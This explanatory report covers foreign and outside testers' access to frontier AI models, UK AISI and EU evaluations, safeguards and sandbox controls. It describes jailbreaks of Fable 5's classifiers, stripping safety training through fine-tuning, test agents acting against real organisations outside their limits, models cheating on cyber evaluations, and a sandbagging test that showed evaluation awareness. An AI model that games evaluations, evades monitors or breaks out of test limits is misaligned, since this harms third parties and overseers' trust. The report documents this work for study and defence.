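# Foreign access to frontier AI models: testing, export law and national security review

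## What does it mean to give a foreign body access to an AI model?

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Most of the companies that train such models are American, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They give governments, companies and individuals in other countries access on widely differing terms. Access to a frontier model can mean that a bank in Frankfurt pays for a coding assistant, or that a British government laboratory examines an unreleased model with its protections switched off.

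### Weights and safeguards

A model is a computer program that turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer or a piece of code. Its abilities come from its weights, the numbers that training gradually adjusts until the outputs are good. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished model is a set of files. Anyone with a copy and enough computing hardware can run it without the developer's knowledge, and can also change it by fine-tuning, which means training it further on new data.

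Many of the skills that make a model useful also make it dangerous, so developers add safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the safeguards for one model. Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests, which builds some of the protection into its weights. Outside the model, smaller AI systems called classifiers check each exchange as it happens and can stop the model from answering. Anthropic also analyses past traffic for patterns of misuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting the model that gets past these defences.

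Someone who obtains a copy of a model's weights does not get the developer's classifiers or monitoring with it, and can remove the trained-in refusals at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, a Meta model with downloadable weights, for under $200 of computing. Llama 2 is an old model, and developers have since tried to build refusals that survive tampering, but Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that retraining on harmful examples can still disable safeguards.

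### Five forms of access

| Form of access | What the recipient can do | Can the developer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary hosted access | Send requests and read answers, with all safeguards on | Yes, at any time |
| Early hosted access | The same, before customers have the model | Yes, though the tester keeps its findings |
| Reduced-safeguard access | Get answers that the safeguards would normally block | Yes, but not the answers already given |
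| Access to internals or fine-tuning | Read the model's inner workings, or retrain it on the host's machines | Yes, but not what the recipient has learned about its design and weak points |
| A copy of the weights | Run the model anywhere, alter it, pass it on | No |

In every row but the last, access is hosted, meaning that the weights stay on computers controlled by the developer or its cloud partner. Users send requests over the network, and the host's machines run the model and return the answers. The host can therefore record traffic, limit it, fix a fault for all users at once, or cut off access. In June 2026, after a US order barred foreigners from two of its models, Anthropic switched both off for every customer worldwide.

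Before the present disputes, *Structured access* (2022) proposed letting users interact with a model under controls instead of handing it over, and discussed the objection that this concentrates power among developers. Later events have supported this objection. By June 2026, organisations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to a single model, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026).

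Early hosted access is ordinary hosted access granted before a model's release, when the developer can still respond to a bad finding by delaying the launch or strengthening a safeguard. Testers usually have little time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, while outside testers of two of Anthropic's Claude models had about a week. Governments can also interrupt early access. In 2026 the US government asked American developers not to show unreleased models to British testers, then dropped the request in October, according to a Telegraph report cited in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

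A tester given reduced safeguards may get a "helpful-only" model, which was never trained to refuse requests, or the ordinary model with its classifiers turned off. Charnock and colleagues class both as black-box access, in which the tester sees only the model's inputs and outputs. Most current third-party evaluations use this kind of access, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026). The term describes how much of the model's inner workings the tester can see, not how much harm its answers could do. Black-box access to a helpful-only model with strong hacking skills is still dangerous in the wrong hands. The developer can close the account, but the user may already have saved or shared a working exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw).

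A tester with what Charnock and colleagues call grey-box access can also see the probability the model gives to each possible next fragment of text, observe some of the activity inside the network, or fine-tune the model on data of the tester's choosing. With white-box access, the tester can inspect and alter all the internal activity and set the fine-tuning objective. White-box access does not necessarily require a copy of the model. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) uses the term "de facto white-box" for an arrangement in which outsiders run whatever analysis they like on the system without copying its weights.

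Some developers sell fine-tuning to customers as a hosted service, so it is not limited to testers. This access carries its own risk. Zhan and colleagues, whose work *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* also cites, used such a service to remove the protections from a model without having its weights.

Once someone else has a copy of a model's weights, the developer can no longer control how it is used. Bengio and colleagues point out that hosting sites can take down a published model but cannot remove the copies people have already stored or reposted. Some developers, including Meta and the Chinese companies DeepSeek and Alibaba, accept this and publish their weights. Developers that withhold their weights could still lose control of them through theft. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres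 may be unable to withstand the best-resourced attackers.

### Testing, defence and commerce

A foreign body may want any of these forms for one of three purposes, and public argument often runs them together.

A government tests a model to judge the worst the model can do and whether its safeguards hold. It therefore has reason to ask for early access, with the protections turned off, and sometimes for access to the model's internals. The main foreign tester is the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which was founded in 2023 and is part of the British science department. It has over 100 technical staff and examines frontier models by voluntary agreement with their developers. Its American counterpart is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department.

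An organisation that uses a model for cyber defence wants to find vulnerabilities in its own software before an attacker does, rather than to study the model. It needs the model's safeguards on hacking relaxed, but it doesn't need access to the model's internals. It may need to use the model for years, whereas a tester needs it for weeks.

Ordinary commercial use asks for the least. The customer pays, the safeguards stay on, and the developer does not examine each user's reasons.

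The same body can fall under more than one heading. NATO and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, received one of Anthropic's strongest models in June 2026, according to a Financial Times report cited in SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026). Both are public bodies, but they got the model through a programme for defenders, and nothing in the report suggests that they were to judge whether it was fit for release. Anthropic also distinguishes defensive from commercial use. Under its *Cyber Verification Program* (2026), an approved organisation may use a reduced-safeguard model on its own code, but needs separate approval to use it in security work for customers.

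Two more American offices can influence or restrict all three uses. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) works on cyber policy and has dealt with developers over the government's approach to new models. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs most US export controls. It can impose a licence requirement on a single company by letter, and the law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says it is doing so more and more.

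### Why hacking skill made access a security question

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to sell to the public. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says this was because the model could surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities. Over a few weeks Anthropic had used it to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting. Another was in FFmpeg, a widely used video program, in a line of code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the flaw. In the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, the model combined several flaws to turn an ordinary user's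 access into complete control of the machine.

These figures come from Anthropic, which gains if its model is seen as powerful. But the company reported the three flaws to the software's maintainers, who have since fixed them, so the examples do not rest on a benchmark score alone.

Cyber ability makes access a pressing question because attackers and defenders both start by finding flaws in software. A model that can find a flaw for the software's owner can also find it for a thief, so the outcome depends on who looks first and how quickly the owner fixes it. Even a known flaw is useful to attackers until everyone has installed the fix. In Anthropic's tests, Mythos took 31 minutes to write an exploit for an already disclosed flaw in the Windows kernel, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*. Anyone with early access to such a model therefore has a head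 start, and a government will care which foreigners get it.

Closed frontier models probably have only a short lead over models with downloadable weights. AI Security Institute researchers compared cyber abilities and found that two recent downloadable models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lead remains this short, refusing a foreign body access to the best hosted model would delay its access to similar cyber abilities by only months.

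Anthropic responded to the timing problem with Project Glasswing, which gave defenders access to the model first. It began with about 50 large technology companies and other operators of critical software. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations based in more than 15 countries, extending the project to new sectors including power, water, healthcare and communications. Each new organisation had to meet security requirements before getting access. By then, the original partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, by Anthropic's count. Partners used the model through Anthropic's own service or through cloud companies, and never received the weights. Amazon offered it only to approved organisations and only in one data-centre region, in Virginia, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now offers Claude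 Mythos Preview (Gated Research Preview)* (2026).

A week after the expansion, Anthropic put the same level of ability on general sale. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) announced two products built on one model. In Fable 5, the public version, classifiers screen for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier triggers, an older and weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user gets a notice. Anthropic set the classifiers to block too much rather than too little, and expected them to trigger in under 5% of sessions. Mythos 5, for Glasswing partners, has the cyber safeguards removed. Anthropic also planned a version for selected biology researchers, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cyber ones on. It keeps records of the traffic for all versions for 30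 days.

A trusted defender's access therefore differs from the public's largely in settings on the host's computers, which the host can change for each account. This also means that a thief who stole the weights behind Fable 5 would have the weights behind Mythos 5, without any of the classifiers.

OpenAI similarly vets users for its own cyber-capable models, and Anthropic still offers a general-use model alongside a restricted one. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported in September that Fable 5.1 was on general release while Mythos 5.1 remained limited to vetted partners, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* presents a further general-use version. In October, Glasswing's members moved into the top tier of the Cyber Verification Program. Anthropic reviews each new applicant to that tier with the US government and may narrow or withdraw access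 it has granted.

### Why testers want more than developers like to give

A tester who sees only the public version of a model learns mostly about its safeguards. If the model fails to write an exploit, the tester may not know whether it lacks the ability or a classifier blocked it. Charnock and colleagues argue that each increase in access reduces this doubt, because testers can see the model's underlying ability with the classifiers off, and can use fine-tuning or a view of the internals to draw out behaviour that no ordinary prompt would reach. They most want to avoid false negatives, where a model has a dangerous ability that nobody finds before release.

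Outside testers do find weaknesses in models. Before Fable 5 went on sale, participants in a public bounty scheme spent over 1,000 hours trying to break its safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, which makes a model behave as if it had no safeguards. By then, AISI had made progress towards one in what Anthropic calls "a brief initial testing window".

Testers accumulate material that an attacker would like to steal, such as half-built universal jailbreaks, lists of weak points in the classifiers and examples of harmful output. They hold this material outside the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues add that a dishonest tester could use a helpful-only model to carry out a cyberattack, and that someone with enough access to the internals might reconstruct details of the model's design or, in the extreme case, its weights. They think leaks are unlikely and the risks are manageable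 with precautions that other industries already use. That judgement rests largely on analogy, and the analogy is imperfect because auditors in other industries, such as banking, don't usually come away with tools for attacking the kind of institution they audit.

Access can be dangerous even without a leak. To measure a model's hacking skill, a tester has to let it run commands, probe machines and try exploits. With the safeguards off, the test environment is the main thing keeping those attempts away from real computers, and the tester, rather than the developer, often builds it.

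## How do foreign governments get to test a model before release?

The British government asks American developers to let it test their models before release, and they are free to refuse. The arrangement goes back to a summit on AI safety that Britain hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. According to Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), 28 countries signed a declaration there, and 11 countries agreed with the leading developers, including Meta, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI, to collaborate on safety evaluations. Britain founded AISI the same month as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in February 2025.

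### An institute without legal powers

AISI is not a regulator. According to techUK (2024), the trade body for British technology firms, developers still decide whether to release a model, and AISI meant its results as early warnings rather than certificates of safety. AISI picks models by estimating how likely each is to have dangerous abilities. The estimate draws on how much computing power was used in training and how widely available the model will be, according to AISI's *AI Safety Institute approach to evaluations*. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) reports that AISI assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025.

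The British science department, DSIT, has published voluntary memoranda with three developers, none of them legally binding. In the *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agreed to continue their joint research into the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, but the memorandum does not mention access before release. The *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is vaguer still, stating that OpenAI's partnership with AISI "may" expand to include a programme for sharing technical information. The *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind on AI opportunities* (2025), which runs for 36 months, goes furthest. In it, Google DeepMind agreed to give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models", but the memorandum does not define "priority", so the company could arguably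 honour it by providing a model on launch day.

These documents cover much more than testing, including public services and data centres. Anthropic has also mentioned separate agreements with AISI and CAISI, under which both tested its safeguards.

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) describes AISI's access to models as dependent on developers' goodwill. That goodwill did not prevent a 17-day interruption in autumn 2026, caused by a White House request to hold models back. In November, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed the lack of statutory powers for model access among ten gaps in Britain's approach in *Guardrails for growth* (2026).

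The British government has sent mixed signals about closing that gap. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026) reports that in October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let it inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems. Yet in early December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected calls for a law requiring independent tests, warning that if Britain regulated alone, it could lose access to technology developed abroad (Business Quarter, *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing*, 2026). The two positions may be compatible, since a power to test some models is different from a requirement to test every model. But Reynolds's worry applies to both, because a developer that dislikes British terms can withhold its models from Britain.

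### How a test runs

AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, published in October 2024, gives the fullest account of the process. Models have changed a great deal since then, but later accounts from AISI and Anthropic describe broadly the same process.

Before the model arrives, AISI writes its tests, runs them on public models to get a baseline, and drafts its report, including the kind of headline claims it expects to make. It calls this preregistration, after the scientific practice of fixing a study's method before seeing the data. Preregistration also saves time when a launch is close. AISI gives each main developer and each pre-release exercise a code name and restricts information to named lists of staff.

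The developer then gives testers access, ideally to more than one version of the model. AISI asks for a helpful-only version as well as the one customers will get, and asks to be able to fine-tune and to switch safeguards on and off. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes a similar range, from unprotected models to fully protected ones. Testers could develop an attack on an easy target and then adapt it to harder ones. Anthropic also supplied prototype safeguards, internal documents about known weaknesses, and its classifiers' scores for each attempt.

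AISI often has to test a checkpoint, a snapshot of the model saved during training, because the final version isn't ready. In 2024 it was considering doing most of its testing on checkpoints, but it saw no settled answer to how closely a checkpoint must resemble the final model.

AISI plans for three levels of testing. Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting. If they reveal a worrying increase in some ability, staff spend another week or two on tailored prompts, new attack strategies and some probing by experts. A large increase calls for several weeks of specialist work, which can include trials comparing how well people do a task with the model and with ordinary tools such as a search engine. AISI described this scheme as its ideal, and real testing windows can be much shorter.

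AISI writes its tests in Inspect, a software framework that it built and made freely available. Inspect gives the model tasks and grades the results. It can also connect the model to tools and let it work through many steps as an agent, a system that acts on its own towards a goal. A second AI model often does the grading, following instructions from subject experts, and AISI compares its grades with those given by humans. According to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, several other national institutes and independent evaluators also use Inspect, which makes it easier for one body to rerun another's test.

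AISI reports its findings to the developer, if possible before launch, and the developer decides how to respond. Each side keeps some things from the other. AISI wants guarantees that the developer will not log its test sessions, and it tries to explain a weakness well enough for the developer to fix it without revealing the whole method. Only some results become public, either on AISI's website or in the system card, a long safety report that a developer publishes with a new model. AISI withholds others because they contain sensitive material.

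### What AISI found in the Mythos models

AISI published its first results on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes the two kinds of test AISI used. One was capture-the-flag challenges, in which a model has to break into a target system and retrieve a hidden "flag". Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at expert-level challenges, which no model could complete before April 2025.

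Because each challenge tests a skill in isolation, AISI also built cyber ranges, which are small simulated networks that an attacker has to cross step by step. One range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete control of a company's network, and AISI estimates that a human would need 20 hours to finish it. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average, against 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview failed on "Cooling Tower", a range that simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part, so the result is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

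A month later AISI tested a newer checkpoint of the same model. Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* that it completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts and "Cooling Tower" in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could be luck. The success on "Cooling Tower" is stronger evidence of improvement, since no model had completed that range before.

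AISI then tested early checkpoints of Mythos 5, and Anthropic published the findings in its *System Card* (2026). Mythos 5 completed "The Last Ones" in 6 of 10 attempts but did not complete "Cooling Tower". AISI had added a harder cyber range, "Doing Life", with antivirus software on every machine, outdated protocols disabled and network traffic protected against tampering. No model has completed it. Mythos 5 reached step 21 of 23 more consistently than any other model, although Mythos Preview completed slightly more steps on average.

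Anthropic found that Mythos 5 matched or beat Mythos Preview across its internal cyber tests, but AISI found Mythos Preview ahead on one range and slightly ahead on another. The results may differ because AISI tested unfinished checkpoints. Even so, readers of the system card learn something they could not have learned from Anthropic's tests alone.

AISI concluded that both models can attack small, weakly protected business networks once they are inside. It did not claim more because its ranges are easier than real networks. Nobody responds to the alarms they record, and the model is told where to start and what to aim for. However, AISI expected scores to rise if it let the models use more computing power. In July 2026, AISI also reported finding cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations, so a high score can overstate a model's skill unless someone checks how the model earned it.

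AISI and its American counterpart jointly tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024. They still work together, and in July 2026 they found that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, trailed the leading closed American models in cyber ability.

### The test of Fable 5's safeguards

For Fable 5, Anthropic gave AISI the final launch version of the cyber safeguards to test whether an attacker could get past them. Within a few hours, AISI's staff had a jailbreak that made the model answer single questions on subjects such as finding and exploiting software flaws. In about two more days, they extended it to longer tasks in which the model acts as an agent. They sometimes got the model to carry out several steps of an attack, but could not reliably make it complete a whole attack. AISI was still testing when Anthropic released the model on 9 June.

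Anthropic expects its classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts. AISI got dangerous answers on the first day, but by launch it had not achieved a universal jailbreak, which is the company's main worry. Whether the classifiers met that expectation therefore depends on what counts as a breach.

The public bounty scheme gives a rough comparison. Participants made about 100,000 attempts and found two jailbreaks, each for a single, fairly simple task. They attacked similar safeguards on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and could neither automate their attempts through Anthropic's programming interface nor return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block. AISI attacked the real product with both automated and manual methods, so its faster progress reflects better access as well as skill. AISI warned against using its times to compare the strength of different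 safeguards.

According to the system card, Britain also contributed indirectly. Trajectory Labs, a private tester, spent about five days trying to apply Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that AISI had published in February. The tester found no universal jailbreak but had some success with single answers.

Anthropic clearly did not have to wait for AISI's complete findings before launching. This matters less because Anthropic can still update the classifiers and planned to keep working with AISI. Testing that starts only after release gives AISI less chance to influence the safeguards, as eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* noted of Mythos 5.1.

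### What EU law adds

The EU can demand access to some models by law. Under Article 92 of its AI Act, the European Commission can evaluate a general-purpose model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. It can require access through the developer's programming interface or other technical means, including source code. It may use this power when the developer's documents are not enough to judge compliance with the Act, or to investigate systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models, could begin enforcement on 2 August 2026. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

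These powers are better suited to checking a model already on sale than to testing one before release, because the Act's duties mostly begin when a company puts a model on the EU market. The code of practice covers part of the period before that. Developers that sign it agree to send the AI Office a report on each new model's risks and safeguards, normally by the time the model goes on the market. In many cases they must also have outside evaluators test the model. These evaluators should get "appropriate" access, a term whose meaning the code leaves largely open, and they don't have to work for a government.

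The EU's legal power did little to settle whether it would get access to Anthropic's Mythos model. In spring 2026 OpenAI gave the European Commission access to a new model, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had not led to comparable access, according to The Parliament Magazine's *Anthropic shuts the EU out of its most advanced cyber AI model*. IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported a Commission spokesman's response that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it got access to Mythos if needed.

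Commission officials flew to San Francisco in late May to negotiate. On 1 June, Dubois and Murgia (2026) reported in *Anthropic offers EU access to Mythos* that Anthropic had offered ENISA access to the model. Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model* described talks about how the European side would keep its access secure. A US order then barred foreigners from Anthropic's newest models, and on 1 July the Commission confirmed that ENISA still had no effective access, according to MLex's *EU to 'intensify' Anthropic discussions over Claude Mythos access* (2026). By September, ENISA was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, according to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*.

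The powers due to take effect in August may have encouraged Anthropic to make its offer. But Anthropic made the offer two months earlier, and it was for a place in Project Glasswing. A European demand also could not have lifted the American order. ENISA began its tests about three months after Anthropic released Mythos 5 to its partners, so even this success was not a test before release.

### What other national institutes have

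Cavanaugh and Camilleri count ten other countries that have set up bodies like AISI, often with British help. Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France and India all have such institutes. None of the six appears to have had access to Mythos in June 2026. Dubois and Murgia described the offer to ENISA as the first extension of access beyond the United States and Britain. Their description covers only Mythos at that time, so the institutes may have received access to models since then or from other developers.

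There is better evidence that these institutes share methods. In 2024, AISI announced partnerships with Canada's institute and with Inria, a French national research institute. An international network of institutes has run joint testing exercises and met in Seoul in July 2026 to work on common practice. Such cooperation need not involve an unreleased model. According to AISI, the April 2024 agreement between Britain and the United States included sharing access to models. Britain's May 2026 agreement with Australia covers information on AI capabilities, testing practice and research findings (UK government, *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks*). Australia also has a memorandum with Anthropic, which the Australian Government (2026) describes as a statement of shared understanding and intent.

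Many governments may need only the findings from another country's tests. After AISI published its Mythos evaluation, Britain's technology secretary, Liz Kendall, said many countries wanted to learn from its work, according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says*. A government that learns a model can take over weakly defended networks can improve its own defences, but it has to trust the British result because it can't repeat the test.

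### Is foreign testing worth the risk?

Supporters of foreign testing can point to expertise that governments have and developers lack. Testers need to know what real attackers are trying to do in order to judge how a model might help them, and governments hold secret information about this. Anthropic credits AISI and CAISI with finding several weaknesses in its classifiers, including a universal jailbreak that led it to restructure its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw. The company benefits from appearing cooperative, but it has little reason to invent failures in its own defences. However, its account does not separate British discoveries from American ones, so a sceptic in Washington could argue that CAISI would have been enough. The Fable 5 test is better evidence of AISI's own contribution.

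AISI's independence is another attraction, because it has no model to sell and can choose which risks to examine. But it relies on developers for access to the next model it tests, which could make it reluctant to embarrass them. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) describes it as "treading a delicate path" while calls for regulation grow. The Fable 5 result is some evidence that this dependence hasn't made AISI reluctant, since Anthropic published AISI's unflattering findings on launch day.

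The United States also benefits from British testing. The White House's *Memorandum of Understanding between the Government of the United States of America* and Britain supports the partnership between CAISI and AISI, including staff exchanges and work to understand the most advanced models. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 shows how this can serve both countries, because both want to know how close Chinese models are to the most advanced American ones.

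But each additional tester is another possible source of leaks. Hurel and colleagues call the security risks of outside access "inadequately standardised". Their seven categories of risk include theft of the model, stolen login details and access that persists after a test should have ended. The study, which Google supported, covers private evaluators, not government regulators, so it applies to AISI only by analogy. Still, the lack of a common standard is at least as awkward between governments. AISI follows British government security rules and adds its own measures, but an American developer has to take much of this on trust. The talks with ENISA also show that agreeing on secure arrangements can take time.

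The case therefore weakens as more institutes get the model, because each one adds to the security risk, while a tenth team is unlikely to find much that the first few missed. This favours giving models to a few well-secured institutes and sharing their findings more widely. The security of those institutes is then crucial, and AISI has had a lapse. In July 2026 it discovered that AI agents in one of its cyber tests had acted against real people and organisations. In October it published an account of the security changes it had made since and the work still to do.

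## What controls can be placed on a tester's access?

With hosted access, the developer decides who gets an account, which version of the model the account can use, and when it closes. The tester controls the machines that run the model's commands, whether those machines can reach the internet, and where the results go. The developer can set terms for these in a contract, but it mostly has to trust the tester to follow them.

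| Control | Who holds the lever | Public evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Named, vetted users | Tester vets its staff, developer opens the accounts | In use |
| Time limit | Developer | In use |
| Volume limit | Developer | In use on public accounts |
| Logging | Developer for traffic, tester for what the model does in the test | In use, though some developers keep no logs of tests |
| Separation from the internet | Tester | In use; Anthropic made it the default for outside cyber tests in August 2026 |
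| Testing on the developer's premises | Developer | Proposed for AI, routine in other industries |
| Secure enclave | Both | Pilots only |
| Rules on storing and publishing results | Developer writes them, tester carries them out | In OpenAI's contracts |
| Duty to report incidents | Tester | Testers have reported incidents, but OpenAI was still reviewing its rules in August 2026 |

### How much access does a good test need?

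In 2023 Bucknall and Trager proposed applying structured access to research, with developers offering outsiders deeper tools through a controlled interface. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argued that auditors need to see more than a model's answers. Charnock and colleagues, who draw on both works, explain that auditors need this because they can try only a tiny share of all possible prompts, and because black-box tests have proved unreliable at finding jailbreaks and backdoors (hidden triggers that change a model's behaviour).

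*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the minimum for an audit, and notes that it works on any model, shows how the system behaves in practice, and carries fewer risks than deeper access.

How much access a tester needs depends on what is being tested. AISI broke through Fable 5's cyber safeguards within hours, which an outsider can do with prompts alone. A model's answers are weaker evidence about whether it is hiding something. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a test by Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform if high scores might block its release. The model still answered correctly. But Apollo could also read its reasoning, and found moderate or stronger signs that the model suspected a test in 52% of the samples from this test, and in none of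 the comparison samples. A tester who saw only the answers would have had no reason to doubt the result.

Charnock and colleagues propose matching access to risk. Black-box access might be enough for a minor update, grey-box access for a model with a large jump in ability, and white-box access when the decision to release depends on the test. Testers also need information, such as the developer's own results and the thresholds at which its classifiers trigger, so they can focus a short test on the weak points.

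### Limits on people, time and volume

AISI already restricts each test to a list of named staff. Charnock and colleagues suggest adding controls that other industries apply to auditors, such as accounts that expire automatically and access limited to what each person's role requires. *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, adds that testers must show they can handle privileged access before they get it. These controls keep out former staff and people with borrowed passwords, but they do little against a vetted tester who turns dishonest. They also make it harder to bring in a specialist halfway through a test.

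Closing testers' accounts after a week gives a thief less time to use a stolen login. A short test also makes it easier for a developer to keep to a launch date. But according to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less usually can't design new methods, build their own tools or repeat failed runs. A longer test before release has to start earlier, on a checkpoint that may differ more from the final model.

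Developers can also cap the number of tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. A cap limits the damage from a misused account, but it can hide the ability that the tester is looking for. When AISI raised the budget on a cyber range from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. A test under a tight cap therefore gives only a lower bound on what a model can do.

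### Logs, results and incidents

A developer that records a tester's traffic can spot misuse and investigate it later, but it also gets a copy of the test questions. If these end up in training data, the next model may score well only because it was trained on them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods protect testers' secrets especially poorly.

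Some developers have agreed not to keep a tester's prompts or the model's responses. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) mentions "zero-data retention where needed", and *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes no-logging arrangements backed by contracts. Only the tester then has a full record, so the developer has to rely on the tester to notice misuse.

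Contracts also cover what testers may publish. In the excerpts OpenAI has released, an unreleased model's outputs and anything a tester discovers by using it are confidential, and testers need OpenAI's written approval to publish. One excerpt ends the duty of confidence after two years, except for trade secrets. Such terms stop testers from publishing dangerous outputs, but they also let a company block criticism. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy, and that no payment depends on a test's result. The excerpts come from agreements with private suppliers, and a government institute may have negotiated different terms.

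Requiring testers to delete their records quickly would leave less for a thief to find, but testers need the records to check their results. For example, METR, a research group that tests models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours after reviewers discounted successes that the model had achieved by cheating.

A duty to report incidents lets the developer suspend an account and look for the same behaviour elsewhere, but it is less useful when reports arrive late. In July 2026 two testers found that OpenAI models had acted outside the limits of their tests. AISI detected the activity on 28 July and contained it within about an hour, but did not tell OpenAI until 3 August, according to OpenAI (2026). AISI had 122 runs to review and may not have known at first that an OpenAI model was involved. A reporting deadline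 would therefore have to specify whether it starts at the first alarm or at a confirmed finding. OpenAI said it would work on clearer notification rules.

### Keeping the test off the internet

At the end of August, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) set out what the company asks of every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test runs in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, whose only outside connection is to the model. The tester keeps the account keys outside the sandbox and checks the configuration before every evaluation.

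Before starting, the tester also has the model study the configuration of the test environment and then try to escape from it, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. The tester confirms that the task is solvable, because a model that can't complete a task as intended tends to look for other ways to do it. Every prompt lists the permitted targets and actions. It should tell the model not to use the internet, rather than that there is no internet, because the latter may turn out to be false. During the run, an automatic monitor tracks the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic. If the model exceeds its limits, the monitor ends the run and alerts a person.

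Isolation makes some tests less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Irregular, a company that tests models for developers, calls controlled internet access "at times critical" for this reason in *Addressing Recent Incidents*. A tester can copy useful tools into the sandbox beforehand, but has to guess which ones the model will need. Anthropic will consider tests with internet access, and works with the tester to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that goes beyond the test's limits.

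AISI used to give models open internet access in its cyber ranges so that they could download tools. After the July incident, it decided that staff must justify such access each time, according to UK AISI's *unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026). It was also building monitoring that could block an action as it happened, and finer network controls for the ranges.

### Could someone copy the model out?

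A tester's connection leads to the machines that hold the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, defines five security levels by the attackers each should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, level 2 professionals making opportunistic attacks, and level 3 criminal syndicates and insiders. Level 4 should stop most standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as state agencies, and level 5 most of their top-priority ones. A foreign institute that held a copy of the weights would need the same level as the developer, because a thief would otherwise target the institute.

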